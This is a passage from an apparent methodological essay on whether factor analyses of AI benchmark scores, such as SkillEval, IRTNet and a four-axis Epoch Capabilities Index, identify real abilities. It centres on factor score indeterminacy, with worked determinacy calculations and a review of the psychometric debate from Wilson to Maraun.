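IRTNet's correlations of zero are what we would expect if each run's axes were arbitrary. If that were the only difference, rotating one run to match another would bring the correlations close to 1. They rise only to between 0.10 and 0.43, so the runs also differ in ways that a rigid rotation cannot undo. Some of these differences may still be harmless, because the alignment keeps the axes at right angles and would not undo stretching or skewing. With hundreds of dimensions, many of the values probably also reflect little more than the random start.

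IRTNet made useful predictions despite its unstable coordinates. On items neither system had seen, it separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than SkillEval (an AUC of about 75 against 72, where 50 is chance). SkillEval was better at comparing AI models within each benchmark.

The correlation of 0.96 shows that SkillEval's axes are repeatable, but not that their labels are right. Every run used the same table of skills, which fixes the axes. The fitting doesn't use the skills' names, so swapping the names "quadratic formula" and "word count constraints" after training would leave the correlation at 0.96. A table that assigned items to the wrong skills would probably also give repeatable axes if every run used it.

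Arda and colleagues tested the labels separately, with mixed results. Three annotators judged 780 skill-item pairs and accepted 83.6% by majority vote. This supports the claim that items need the skills listed for them, but it does not show whether the list omits other skills. The labels also changed when the language model could read a worked solution. Word overlap between labels made with and without a solution was 0.37, compared with 0.73 between two runs without solutions. A second language model showed no overall preference between the two sets of labels.

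A stricter test is whether the estimated skills predict anything that ordinary scores don't. Arda and colleagues correlated each skill with accuracy on unseen items that need it, after removing the effect of each AI model's overall accuracy. The average correlation was 0.35, but it was still 0.22 when they shuffled the items' skills within each benchmark, so much of it does not depend on having the right labels. When they removed the effect of accuracy on the 38 subtasks that make up the benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.021. At least by this measure, the hundred named skills add almost no predictive information beyond the subtask scores.

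Another experiment left MuSR and IFEval out of training. SkillEval then predicted results on those two benchmarks no better than chance (its AUC was 0.469, and chance is 0.5), although most of their items needed skills it had learned from the other three benchmarks. Truly general abilities should have carried over better.

### Four axes for the Epoch Capabilities Index

A Bayesian version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, built in August 2026, has four axes instead of one. It covers AI models and groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts. Only about 6% of its score matrix is filled, and without further assumptions, repeated runs converged on two different sets of axes.

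The index's builders had already required every loading to be positive, which rules out an axis that contrasts mathematics with reading. They then added two assumptions. The first is an ordering of people in which, for example, a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis. With this alone, the runs still disagreed on the axes. The second is a mild expectation that each new release in a family of AI models improves on the one before. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed, and the index predicted left-out scores better than it did without them, which is some evidence in their favour. With three axes instead of four, however, the runs disagreed again.

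These assumptions are partly about abilities themselves. For example, expecting steady improvement would make it harder to find an axis for an ability that had really declined in newer AI models. The names come from the benchmarks closest to each axis: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The eight benchmarks that define the legacy axis most purely were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so the axis may partly reflect when people used the tests. Despite agreement about the axes, the ten runs differ on where AI models and humans stand on them. In six runs, the best AI models are probably above the average human on fluid intelligence, and in the other four they are below.

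### The same axes in different sets of models

A defender of these methods can reply that repeatability is evidence when the data change too. Rerunning SkillEval with a new random start tests only the training procedure. If the same rule gave the same axes for models from separate developers, released in different years, the axes would be harder to dismiss as a convention. They would still depend on the rule, but something stable in the benchmarks would have to explain why the results were consistent.

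The usual measure of agreement is the congruence coefficient. If xⱼ and yⱼ are the loadings of benchmark j on the factor from each of two sets of AI models, it is

c = Σⱼ xⱼyⱼ / √(Σⱼ xⱼ² × Σⱼ yⱼ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine of the angle between two factors' lists of loadings, so it runs from −1 to 1. By convention, factors are treated as fairly similar if the coefficient is between 0.85 and 0.94, and as the same if it is 0.95 or more.

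These thresholds are too low for benchmarks that all correlate positively. In the invented example, the mathematics factor from the independent skills and the one from the correlated skills have a congruence of 0.97, although mathematics and reading are related in only one of the two descriptions. The independent mathematics factor also has a congruence of 0.86 with the general factor. Suppose a general factor has loadings of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on four benchmarks in one set of AI models, and 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in another. The order is reversed, but the congruence is 0.96. A useful comparison would therefore also report the coefficient for axes chosen by a different rule.

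Differences between the sets can be more informative than agreement. Suppose the first set of AI models gives the invented table, and the second set has the same loadings but twice the variance in one ability. The analyst keeps both sets on the same scale and compares covariances, which are correlations before standardising. If the ability is mathematics and the independent-skills description is true, the covariance between the two reading benchmarks rises by 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2). If the correlated-skills description is true, the covariance does not change, because reading benchmarks do not load on mathematics. If the ability is the general factor, the covariance rises by 0.50. A second set can therefore separate descriptions that the first cannot, provided that only one factor's variance has changed, although detecting a rise of 0.04 would take a great many models.

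Arda and colleagues made a similar comparison, but of the relations between skills rather than the axes. They looked for pairs of skills in which AI models that master the rarer skill nearly always master the more common one, and repeated the search within five families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Phi. For any two families, between 9% and 31% of the links found in at least one appeared in both. Part of the disagreement is noise, since changing the threshold for mastery from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 also changed many of the links. But the pattern of abilities still differed considerably between families, even though SkillEval used the same hundred axes for all five.

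## Why a model's position on a factor is not determined by its scores

Even if an analyst has settled the axes by one of these rules and knows every loading exactly, as if she had tested an unlimited number of AI models, she cannot determine a particular AI model's position on a factor from its scores. Psychologists call this factor score indeterminacy. According to Peeters, Wilson first raised it in a review of Spearman's 1927 book on human abilities, and Guttman gave it a general treatment in 1955. It affects confirmatory factor analysis as much as exploratory.

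The AI model from the earlier example has standardised scores of 1.2 and 0.8 in mathematics and 0.4 and −0.4 in reading. These four scores depend on six unknowns, which are the model's values on two common factors and four unique factors. An analyst who has only this model's scores can therefore choose any values for the common factors and set the unique factors to make up the difference.

The restrictions come from the factor model's assumptions about variances and correlations, which apply to the AI models as a group. They greatly narrow the possibilities, but p columns of scores still cannot determine p + m unobserved columns.

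### The best estimate

The usual estimate is the regression score, the linear prediction of a factor from the benchmarks. The analyst can compute it without ever observing the factor, because the loadings and factor correlations already give the correlation between each benchmark and each factor. In matrix notation, with Σ for the correlation matrix of the benchmarks, it is

f̂ = ΦΛ'Σ⁻¹x

When the invented table is rotated to a general factor and a contrast, this gives each benchmark a weight of 0.30 for the general factor. For the contrast, the weights are 0.41 on the mathematics benchmarks and −0.41 on the reading ones. The estimated scores for the AI model above are therefore 0.61 on the general factor and 0.82 on the contrast.

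Determinacy, written ρ², is the squared correlation between the factor and this estimate. For a single factor, or for uncorrelated factors that meet the restriction computer programs add in maximum likelihood estimation, it has a simple form:

ρ² = S/(1 + S)

Here S is the sum, over all benchmarks, of the squared loading divided by the unique variance. For the general factor, S is 4 × 0.50/0.32 = 6.25, so ρ² is 0.86. For the contrast, S is 4 × 0.18/0.32 = 2.25, so ρ² is 0.69. These values and the other worked benchmark figures below are calculated from the formulas and do not come from a published study.

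How well the scores determine a factor depends on the choice of axes. The two independent skills each have a ρ² of 0.78, and the two correlated skills each have 0.82. As long as the axes are uncorrelated, the two ρ² values sum to 1.55, so a rotation that makes one factor better determined makes the other less well determined.

The regression score is the best linear estimate, but it does not satisfy the factor model. Its variance is ρ² instead of 1, so the estimates are less spread out than the true values. It also correlates with the estimated unique factors, although the model requires common and unique factors to be uncorrelated.

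The correlation between estimates of two factors can also differ from the correlation between the factors themselves. *The trade-off between factor score determinacy and the preservation of inter-factor correlations* (2023) compares this bias with the determinacy lost by using scores that keep the right correlations. In the invented example, the correlated skills correlate at 0.47 but their regression scores correlate at 0.55, so a researcher who used those scores to report how strongly the skills are related would overstate the relation here. Adjusting the scores to restore 0.47 lowers ρ² only from 0.817 to 0.815.

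If the factors and unique factors follow normal distributions, 1 − ρ² is also the variance of the factor around its estimate for every AI model. The AI model above would then have a 95% range of −0.12 to 1.34 on the general factor and −0.27 to 1.90 on the contrast. Its mathematics scores are clearly higher than its reading scores, but its range on the contrast includes zero, so we cannot be confident that it specialises in mathematics.

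### Guttman's construction

Guttman showed that an analyst can build many complete sets of factor scores that satisfy every assumption of the factor model exactly and disagree with one another. The gap between factor and estimate is therefore not ordinary measurement error around one true value. The steps for one factor are as follows.

1. Compute the regression score f̂ for every AI model. Its variance is ρ².
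2. Take any variable s with variance 1 that has no correlation with any of the benchmarks. A column of random numbers will do, once the analyst has removed its chance correlations with the scores.
3. Add them together: f′ = f̂ + √(1 − ρ²) × s.
4. Define each unique factor as the remainder of the benchmark's score after subtracting its loading times f′.

The new variable f′ has variance ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, as the model requires. Its correlation with each benchmark equals that benchmark's loading, because f̂ has the right covariances and s adds nothing to them. The remainders therefore do not correlate with f′. They do not correlate with one another either, because the factor accounts for all of the correlation between any two benchmarks when the model fits.

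The data cannot show that f′ is wrong, even though part of f′ is random numbers. With several factors, Guttman's method adds a separate arbitrary variable for each and mixes these variables so that the factors keep their correlations. Peeters notes that there are infinitely many ways to do this.

Subtracting the random part instead of adding it gives a second valid factor, f″ = f̂ − √(1 − ρ²) × s. The two share f̂ and have opposite random parts, so their correlation is ρ² − (1 − ρ²), or

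2ρ² − 1

The minimum correlation is the lowest possible correlation between two valid versions of a factor. In the invented table, it is 0.72 for the general factor and 0.38 for the contrast.

To illustrate the disagreement, call the earlier AI model A and suppose that a second model, B, scores 0.7 on all four benchmarks. Suppose also that the random column is 1 for A and −1 for B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
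| Estimated general factor, f̂ | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| First version, f′ | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Opposite version, f″ | 0.24 | 1.22 |

B is ahead on the estimate and on the opposite version, but A is ahead on the first version. Both versions have the same loadings, reproduce the same correlations, and give both AI models exactly the benchmark scores they obtained. For the general factor, these reversals mostly affect AI models with similar estimates, but for the contrast, where the random part is larger (0.55 against 0.37), they can affect models whose estimates are further apart.

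### The cone

We can draw variables as arrows, so that the cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between the variables. Every valid version of a factor has length 1 and makes the same angle with the arrow for the regression score. The versions therefore form a cone around that arrow, like the ribs of an umbrella around the handle. Versions on opposite sides of the cone are the least correlated. The angle between them is twice the angle between either version and the regression score, and its cosine is the minimum correlation.

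In the invented table, each version of the general factor lies 22° from the estimate, and opposite versions are 44° apart. For the contrast, the angles are 34° and 67°. Peeters illustrates the case where ρ² is 0.5. The factor and its estimate then correlate at 0.71, which many researchers would consider strong, but the angles are 45° and 90°, so two valid versions of the same factor can be uncorrelated. When ρ² is below 0.5, they can correlate negatively.

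Some papers use "determinacy" for ρ and others for ρ². A reported determinacy of 0.8 implies a minimum correlation of 0.28 if it is ρ and 0.60 if it is ρ².

### How strong the loadings have to be

When p benchmarks all have the same loading λ on a single factor, the formula for determinacy becomes

ρ² = pλ²/(1 + (p − 1)λ²)

In *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?*, Beauducel and Hilger (2023) suggest that a factor score should share at least 50% of its variance with the factor, and call 80% or 90% a more reasonable standard.

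| Benchmarks | Loading of each | ρ² | Minimum correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 27 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 91 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

For four variables and a target of 90%, their text gives the required loading as 0.69, but that is the squared loading. The loading itself has to be 0.83. Four benchmarks with loadings of 0.69 reach a ρ² of only 0.78.

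The last row approximates the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found in twelve tests, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, equivalent to a typical loading of 0.81. Treating it as the only factor is a simplification, because their bifactor model also includes a narrower factor and correlations between some unique factors. Three of the twelve tests are nearly duplicates, and counting them as one would lower ρ² to 0.95 and the minimum correlation to 0.90. Even so, two versions of this factor would rank AI models in much the same order.

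Haznitrama and colleagues' general factor is about as well determined. All ten of their benchmarks had loadings above 0.76. If those are loadings on a common factor, ρ² is at least 0.93 and the minimum correlation is at least 0.86.

Scores also determine a model's position on a factor less well when the models are more alike, because loadings fall. In an example from Beauducel and Hilger, ten tests each load 0.6 on a factor, and two groups of people differ by half a standard deviation on every test. Removing that group difference lowers ρ² from 0.88 to 0.85.

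In Krakauer's data, the first component's 90% share of the variance in five benchmarks implies a mean correlation of about 0.88. A single common factor with equal loadings would then have a ρ² of 0.97. After he removed the trend in release date, the mean correlation was 0.71, which gives a ρ² of 0.92 and a minimum correlation of 0.85 between alternative sets of factor scores. In his last period, the mean correlation on four benchmarks was 0.43, which gives a ρ² of 0.75 and a minimum correlation of 0.50. These last estimates are very uncertain because they come from only four AI models, but a general factor may well be less determinate among leading AI models than in a table that also includes GPT-2.

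All these calculations treat the loadings as known, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them, and with few cases the estimated ρ² tends to be too high. Beauducel and Hilger (2021), in *Coefficients of factor score determinacy for mean plausible values*, simulated Bayesian factor analyses in which the true factor scores were available for comparison. With five uncorrelated factors, six variables loading 0.4 on each, and 200 cases, the estimated correlation between a factor and its best estimate averaged 0.76, while the true correlation was 0.70. The estimated correlation implies a minimum correlation of 0.14, but the true minimum is about zero. With loadings of 0.8, the bias nearly disappeared (0.961 against 0.955). Many benchmark studies have fewer than 200 AI models, so their weak factors could look more determinate than they are.

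According to the Personality Project's documentation for psych, a package for the statistical language R, a factor analysis function in the package reports the squared correlation between factor scores and factors by default, so analysts do not need to calculate it by hand.

### General factors and minor ones

The invented table is small, and its contrast has fairly large loadings. A more realistic example has twelve benchmarks, three in each of four categories, such as mathematics, coding, science and reading. Benchmarks correlate at 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, the medians that Epoch AI reported. A factor model can reproduce these correlations with a general factor that has a loading of 0.82 on every benchmark, plus a factor for each category with loadings of 0.33 on its three benchmarks.

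The general factor has a ρ² of 0.94 and a minimum correlation of 0.88, but each category factor has a ρ² of 0.47 and a minimum correlation of −0.06. Two researchers could therefore agree on all twelve columns of scores and on every loading, and still have "mathematics" factors with no positive correlation. The mathematics factor is what the mathematics benchmarks share beyond general ability, and a researcher needs it to call one AI model a specialist in mathematics and another a generalist.

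An oblique rotation gives four correlated skills, and each benchmark loads 0.89 on its own skill and zero on the others. Each skill has a ρ² of 0.94, but the skills correlate at 0.86, so a mathematics factor of this kind is mostly general ability, which is the part the scores determine well.

The indeterminacy is therefore small for a strong general factor and large for the minor factors that would separate one skill from another. A claim that AI model A is more capable overall than B will usually hold despite this. A claim that A and B are equally capable overall but that A has more "reasoning" is much less certain, unless several benchmarks load highly on the reasoning factor itself.

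Published loadings can sometimes guarantee a minimum determinacy (ρ²). If the factors are uncorrelated, a benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor. The regression score predicts the factor at least as well as any single benchmark, so ρ² is at least the largest squared loading. In Maimon and colleagues' study, QNLI loads 0.92 on the entailment factor, so that factor has a ρ² of at least 0.85 and a minimum correlation of at least 0.69. The guarantee is weaker for the graduate-level reasoning factor, which would interest most readers more. GPQA loads 0.68 on that factor, which by itself guarantees a ρ² of only 0.46, though the true value could be much higher because the other 43 tasks also contribute.

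Indeterminacy also affects attempts to explain a skill. Angelelli, in *Extended Tetrad Analysis in Factor Modelling*, notes that if factor scores are not unique, neither are their correlations with outside variables. The arbitrary variable s is uncorrelated with the benchmarks but can correlate with anything else.

Suppose the proportion of mathematics in an AI model's training data correlates 0.4 with the regression score for the contrast in the invented table, and has no other relation to the benchmark scores. Its correlation with the contrast factor itself could then be anything from −0.18 to 0.84, so even the sign is uncertain. If the proportion correlated 0.4 with the estimated general factor instead, the range for the general factor would be 0.03 to 0.71. The correlation of 0.4 describes the scores, and drawing a conclusion about the underlying skill from it requires a further assumption.

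### Whether more benchmarks solve the problem

In the equal-loading formula, ρ² approaches 1 as p grows, whatever the loading. Piaggio showed this in the 1930s for Spearman's general factor, and Peeters's main theorem extends the result to several correlated factors. As the number of variables tends to infinity, the indeterminate part of each factor shrinks to zero, so every valid version of the factor converges on the regression score.

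The theorem requires that the number of factors stay fixed as benchmarks are added, and that a fixed proportion of the benchmarks load on each factor. The ratio of each nonzero loading to the square root of the benchmark's unique variance must also stay above some positive minimum. If each new benchmark were much weaker than the last, the sum of these ratios could stop growing. Individual benchmarks may be weak as long as there are enough of them.

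The proof starts from the matrix (Φ⁻¹ + Λ'Ψ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹, which gives the factor variance that the benchmarks leave undetermined. Peeters shows that, for each factor, this variance is smaller than the corresponding entry of (Λ'Ψ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹, and that this entry approaches 1 divided by the sum of the factor's squared, rescaled loadings. If infinitely many loadings are above a minimum, that sum is infinite and the undetermined variance is zero. Any finite set of benchmarks leaves some indeterminacy because the sum is finite.

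The convergence does not require normally distributed factors. But Peeters has hundreds or thousands of variables in mind, as in genetics or imaging, and suggests that the model may not suit traditional psychological surveys. Benchmark tables, with 10 to 50 columns, are closer in size to those surveys.

One step in the proof relies on the loading patterns of different factors becoming almost perpendicular as p grows, with a probability that approaches 1. This holds for patterns drawn at random but may not for those of benchmarks.

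Suppose researchers add 100 benchmarks to the invented table, each with loadings of 0.5 on both independent skills and a unique variance of 0.5. Each skill then has 104 benchmarks with loadings of at least 0.2. The general factor's ρ² rises from 0.86 to 0.99, but the contrast's ρ² stays at 0.69 because the new benchmarks draw equally on both skills and so provide no information about the difference between them. The ρ² of each independent skill rises to 0.84, and adding more benchmarks of this kind could never raise it above 0.85. Adding two more pure mathematics benchmarks and two more pure reading benchmarks, like those already in the table, would raise the contrast's ρ² to 0.82.

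In the example with four categories, adding benchmarks to the existing categories without limit would raise ρ² only to 0.76 for the category factors and 0.96 for the general factor. Each category would then work like a single test of general ability, and there would be only four such tests. The general factor becomes fully determinate only if researchers also keep adding new categories.

Peeters remarks that factors defined by other factors are likely to be poorly determined, because few lower-order factors represent them. Ilić and Gignac originally planned a model with one such factor, a general factor above four abilities. Peeters extends the argument to deep generative neural networks, whose higher layers usually have fewer units below them, and connects it with a known failure in which a layer's hidden variables stop carrying information about the data.

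Adding questions to an existing benchmark helps even less, because it reduces random error but not the benchmark's specific part, such as the effect of its answer format.

The one exception to the need for many variables is a benchmark that has a unique variance of exactly zero and loads on only one factor. Its score is that factor on a different scale, so ρ² is 1. Statisticians call a unique variance of zero a Heywood case. *Conditions for factor (in)determinacy in factor analysis* gives conditions under which a finite number of variables determines a factor, and extends Guttman's proof to cases of this sort. Someone who defines mathematical ability as the score on the MATH benchmark makes it determinate in the same way, but also counts the benchmark's mislabelled answers as part of the ability.

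### Principal component scores

Principal components do not have this problem, because they depend only on the observed scores. If the eigenvalues are distinct, two analysts with the same table get the same component scores for each AI model, apart from the sign.

AI model A's score of 1.0 on the first component is exact, but it is only an estimate of the model's position on a common factor. In the invented table, the regression score for the general factor and the first principal component are both proportional to the sum of the four scores, so they rank AI models identically. Both correlate 0.93 with the general factor. Unique variance makes up 14% of the first component's variance and 31% of the second's. These shares equal the amounts by which the determinacies of the general factor (0.86) and the contrast (0.69) fall short of 1, because all the unique variances in the table are equal.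 If they were unequal, the first component would be a slightly worse estimate of the general factor than the regression score.

The factor model treats the factor as the cause of the test results, but a computed factor score, like a component, is a weighted sum of those results. Beauducel, Leue and Hilger (2016) therefore argue, in *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators*, that an analyst who uses such scores should check how well the scores themselves reproduce the correlations between the tests, even if the factor model fits.

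The factor model fits the invented table perfectly, but their formula for this check gives correlations of 0.84 within a subject, where it should give 0.68, and 0.32 across subjects. The two principal components also give 0.84 and 0.32.

Calling a component score a factor score therefore means assuming that ρ² is 1. That assumption is only slightly wrong for a first component with strong, even weights. It is riskier for later components, which researchers have named after particular skills. An AI model's value on Ruan and colleagues' third component is an exact summary of its benchmark scores, but because the component mostly reflects HumanEval, the value could be a poor guide to programming ability on any other test.

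## Whether an indeterminate factor can name a real ability

An analyst who calls a factor "mathematical ability" assumes that the name refers to one variable. Guttman's construction yields many variables that satisfy the factor model equally well, and psychologists have argued since the 1920s about whether such a name refers to anything. Some critics concluded that it does not, while defenders replied that the factor exists and the scores leave only its value uncertain.

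### The criticism from Wilson to Schönemann

The mathematician Edwin Wilson heard Spearman talk about his new book, *The Abilities of Man*, at a dinner at Harvard. Wilson tried to explain to him and the other guests that the theory might not define its general factor uniquely, but none of them could follow the argument. Wilson repeated the argument in a 1928 review of the book and kept publishing on the problem for more than a decade.

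Spearman's theory specifies *g* only by its relations to the tests and to their specific parts. According to Peeters, Wilson showed that more than one constructed variable could satisfy those relations. The equations therefore do not identify a single *g*. Steiger (1979), in *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's Some Interesting Parallels*, found that psychologists lost sight of this dispute while developing and popularising factor analysis with several factors. When it returned in the 1970s, both sides repeated many of the old arguments.

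In 1955 Guttman measured the problem with the minimum correlation between valid versions of a factor. Researchers name a factor by choosing a word that covers the tests that load on it. Every valid version of the factor has the same loadings, so the word fits all of them equally well. In the invented table, two versions of the contrast between mathematics and reading can correlate at only 0.38, so "specialises in mathematics" could describe two rather different properties of an AI model.

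Peeters states the general result that, unless the minimum correlation is 1, the loadings and factor correlations do not fix the meaning of the factors. This weakens the common defence that indeterminacy matters only to people who need factor scores, because a researcher who reports only loadings still has to say what the factors mean.

In 1972, Schönemann and Wang connected indeterminacy with maximum likelihood estimation, which was then becoming practical. For the uncorrelated factors that this method returns, the minimum correlation between two versions of a factor is 1 − 2/e, where e is the factor's eigenvalue after the analyst has divided each test's scores by the square root of its unique variance. All versions of a factor are guaranteed to correlate positively only if e is above 2. With the usual statistical test for the number of factors, analysts check only whether e exceeds 1 by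 more than chance would produce. In a large enough sample, a factor with an e of 1.5 will pass, although two versions of it can correlate at −0.33. Collecting more data can therefore lead an analyst to report more factors whose names are nearly meaningless.

The criticism is sound against anyone who defines the factor by the equations, but a real ability could still have produced the scores. If one did, it would be one of the valid versions of the factor, and the scores would not be enough to identify which one.

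### One unknown variable or many

McDonald replied in 1974 that Guttman's index measures the wrong thing. In his view, each person has one unknown value on the factor, so an index should measure how well the tests predict that value, as ρ² does. Guttman's index is instead the minimum correlation between constructed versions of the factor, at most one of which can be the real one. For the contrast in the invented table, McDonald would report 0.69 and Guttman 0.38.

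Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, gives an example in which McDonald's premise is plainly true. Across house fires, the number of fire engines correlates with the cost of the damage, because larger fires bring more engines and do more harm. Among fires of the same size, the correlation should disappear. If we add a third record, the hours it took to put the fire out, and each record loads 0.8 on the size of the fire, then ρ² is 0.84, and Guttman's method can still build two versions of "fire size" that correlate at only 0.68. Fires nevertheless have a definite size, because an investigator can measure the burnt area. She could also check that the three records stop correlating among fires of equal size.

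Benchmark scores do not allow this check. The factor model implies that benchmarks are uncorrelated among AI models with the same factor value, but, as Peeters points out, the observed scores cannot show whether this is true. McDonald's reply works when there is independent reason to believe in a single underlying variable, which the equations do not provide. A good fit shows only that some variable could explain the correlations. Steiger writes that the early factor analysts found it "almost magical" that they could test whether such a variable might exist without ever observing it.

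In the 1980s, Bartholomew argued that psychometricians had treated the factor as an unknown constant when it is a random variable. The factor model gives a distribution for the factor before anyone has taken a test. Bayes' rule gives a narrower distribution, the posterior, for an individual whose scores are known. He took indeterminacy to be the width of the posterior, so in his view an analyst who reports that width has fully accounted for it.

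This is useful for comparing AI models. In the earlier example, A and B had estimates of 0.61 and 0.85 on the general factor, and Guttman's construction could put either one ahead. If the factors are normally distributed, Bartholomew's approach gives B a 68% chance of having the higher value, which is more informative than knowing only that either order is possible.

Peeters agrees that analysts should report the uncertainty but denies that this resolves the problem, partly because the estimate at the centre of the posterior does not satisfy the factor model. To illustrate how much the scores can still vary, he takes a factor whose ρ² is 0.5 and draws one set of scores from each end of the 95% range. Nearly all the scores are positive in one set and negative in the other. This example exaggerates the variation a little, because shifting everybody in the same direction breaks the model's assumption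 that the factor has a mean of zero.

A more serious problem is that the 68% applies equally to every normally distributed version of the factor. The calculation uses only the scores, the loadings and the assumption of normality, which are the same for all of these versions, so B would have the same 68% chance of being ahead on a version built partly from random numbers. Bartholomew's method therefore describes the uncertainty correctly if there is one real factor, but it gives no reason to think that there is.

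### Adding more tests

In 1978, Mulaik and McDonald examined another response to indeterminacy, for models with a single common factor. It treats the tests in a study as a sample from a larger domain of possible tests that all share the factor, and defines the factor as the variable that the tests approach as researchers add more of them from this domain. Piaggio's result guarantees this convergence. But the approach also assumes that the tests in hand belong to only one such domain, which is doubtful.

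Suppose two analysts start from the same five benchmarks. Each benchmark loads 0.7 on a single factor, so every pair correlates at 0.49 and ρ² is 0.83. One analyst adds twenty coding tests, and the other adds twenty vision tests. All the new tests also load 0.7, and a one-factor model fits each set of 25 tests perfectly. For both analysts, ρ² is now 0.96, and it would approach 1 if they kept adding tests of the same kind. Each has a nearly determinate factor and could reasonably call it general capability.

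The two factors can still differ. The five shared benchmarks determine only 83% of the factor's variance, and the coding tests can determine the remaining 17% in one way and the vision tests in another. If these remaining parts are uncorrelated, the two factors correlate at 0.83. In the worst case, an AI model that is better at code than its five benchmark scores predict is worse at vision by the same amount. The factors then correlate at 0.66, the minimum for the original five benchmarks.

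In this worst case, the five benchmarks might give AI model C an estimate of 0.8 on the factor and model D an estimate of 0.5, while C leans towards vision and D towards code, each by one standard deviation.

| | Coding analyst | Vision analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Loading of each shared benchmark | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| ρ² with 25 tests | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| C's value on the factor | 0.38 | 1.22 |
| D's value on the factor | 0.92 | 0.08 |

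The analysts rank C and D in opposite orders. In the earlier example of a reversal, a column of random numbers caused the difference, but here real tests support both rankings.

If the analysts pooled their 45 tests, they would discover the conflict, because a coding test and a vision test would correlate at 0.32, whereas a single factor implies 0.49. A two-factor model would not fit either, because the unique parts of the five shared benchmarks would have to correlate negatively, which the standard model forbids. Adding tests therefore settles the question only for tests that somebody has analysed together and found to share one factor, not for those another analyst might have added.

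Steiger objects that nobody has shown how to define the infinite domain without circularity. If the domain is the set of tests that share the factor, we must know what the factor is before we can say which tests belong. In 1990, Mulaik tried to make the idea more practical by describing a sequence of studies, each with more tests than the last, that check whether the earlier factors hold up. Steiger answers that indeterminacy disappears only in a "factor analytic never-never land", because even if the earlier factors do hold up, the latest study determines the factor only as well as its own tests allow.

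If the earlier factors fail to hold up, he adds, the researcher can excuse the failure by saying that the new tests came from the wrong domain, that the people tested were different, or that chance interfered. The coding analyst could say that the vision tests come from the wrong domain, and the vision analyst could say the same of the coding tests. Deciding between them would require an account of general capability that does not come from either factor analysis. Angelelli raises the related possibility that a measure's meaning changes with the collection of measures it belongs to. The five shared benchmarks could be an example, since each analyst would explain them by a different ability.

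### What makes a variable a common factor

*Multivariate Behavioral Research* devoted a special issue to the dispute in 1996. In the main article, Maraun traced the disagreement to the question of what makes a variable a common factor. He held that the only criterion is whether the variable satisfies the equations of the factor model. When the model fits, infinitely many variables do, so he concluded that all of them are common factors and that it makes no sense to ask which is the real one. He thought Bartholomew's side had taken the idea of a single hidden entity from metaphors and from other uses of the word "factor" and mistaken it for part of the model.

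Maraun is right that the model contains no such entity. But his conclusion also requires that nothing outside the model can help decide what the factor is, and the fire example suggests otherwise. "Size of the fire" has a meaning before anyone analyses the records, and a variable made partly from random numbers doesn't have that meaning, however well it fits. So his argument is strongest when researchers have no idea of the ability until they see the loadings and then make up a name for it, as often happens in exploratory studies.

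McDonald replied to Maraun that if indeterminacy is a reason to discard the common factor model, psychologists must also discard almost all their methods of measurement. These include item response theory, which uses an unobserved ability to predict whether a person will answer a question correctly. Ward's *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory* supports the comparison. Generalizability theory treats a test result as a sample from all the comparable results a person might have produced, and estimates how well the result represents them. Ward shows that the average of all these results is indeterminate in the same sense as a factor, to an extent that depends on the reliability of the data.

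McDonald's argument shows that accepting Maraun's conclusion would have unwelcome consequences, but the conclusion may still be true. McDonald's own solution was again to define the attribute by a domain of behaviour. He conceded that this demands clearer concepts than most researchers who use factor analysis have. The analysis cannot determine what mathematical ability covers, so researchers have to specify that before they begin.

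The commentaries did not reconcile the two sides. Peeters describes their views as often in sharp conflict, and regards the journal issue as the last broad treatment of the subject in psychometrics. Maraun went further in a book-length manuscript, *Myths and confusions* (2003). Its table of contents lists as a myth the idea that a latent variable model is a "detector". Its last part covers "replacement variate generators", methods that construct a new variable to stand in for the observed ones.

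In 2019, Rigdon, Becker and Sarstedt took a more practical approach and proposed treating indeterminacy as measurement uncertainty in the sense used in the physical sciences, where a measurement is incomplete without a statement of its uncertainty. They were mainly concerned with the link between a factor and the concept it is supposed to represent. Indeterminacy makes that link uncertain, so they recommended that researchers quantify the uncertainty and try to reduce it.

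Both sides could accept this advice, since they agree about the value of ρ². But an uncertainty range for the length of a table is informative because everyone knows what length is. If a researcher has named a factor from its loadings, the range would measure how precisely the scores locate a variable, but it wouldn't identify that variable.

### What would make the name true

Steiger lists four reasons for fitting a common factor model. An analyst may want to find a common cause, as with the fires, or to recover signals from noisy sensors, such as electrodes that record brain activity. She may want to estimate the true score behind an imperfect test. These three aims assume that something exists apart from the scores, but the fourth, reducing many measures to a few, does not. What would make "this component is mathematical ability" true depends on which kind of aim she has.

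Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in 2003 that the usual use of latent variable models makes sense only on a realist view. The mathematics does not settle whether the latent variable exists, but a researcher who says that the variable explains the scores, or that an estimate of it may be wrong, is committed to an attribute that exists whether or not anyone measures it. Differences in this attribute must cause differences in the scores. If the tests defined the attribute, every new set of tests would define a new one, and no estimate could be mistaken.

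On this view, a principal component cannot be mathematical ability, because it is a weighted sum of the scores and so cannot cause them. At best, it estimates the ability. It does so only if AI models differ in some single attribute, those differences produce the differences in their mathematics scores, and the component tracks this attribute rather than another version of the factor. A realist would say that at most one of the two analysts has found the ability that produces the scores on the five benchmarks. Indeterminacy then limits what we can learn from the scores, but does not make the ability itself vague.

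Borsboom and colleagues also distinguish differences between people from processes within one person. Comparing many people can show at most that an attribute explains why some do better than others, not that each person's mind contains a corresponding part. Likewise, two AI models might have the same value on a factor but get their answers in quite different ways. The main weakness of realism is that it defines what would make the claim true but provides no way to check it. A factor model's good fit is weak evidence because other causal structures can imply the same correlations.

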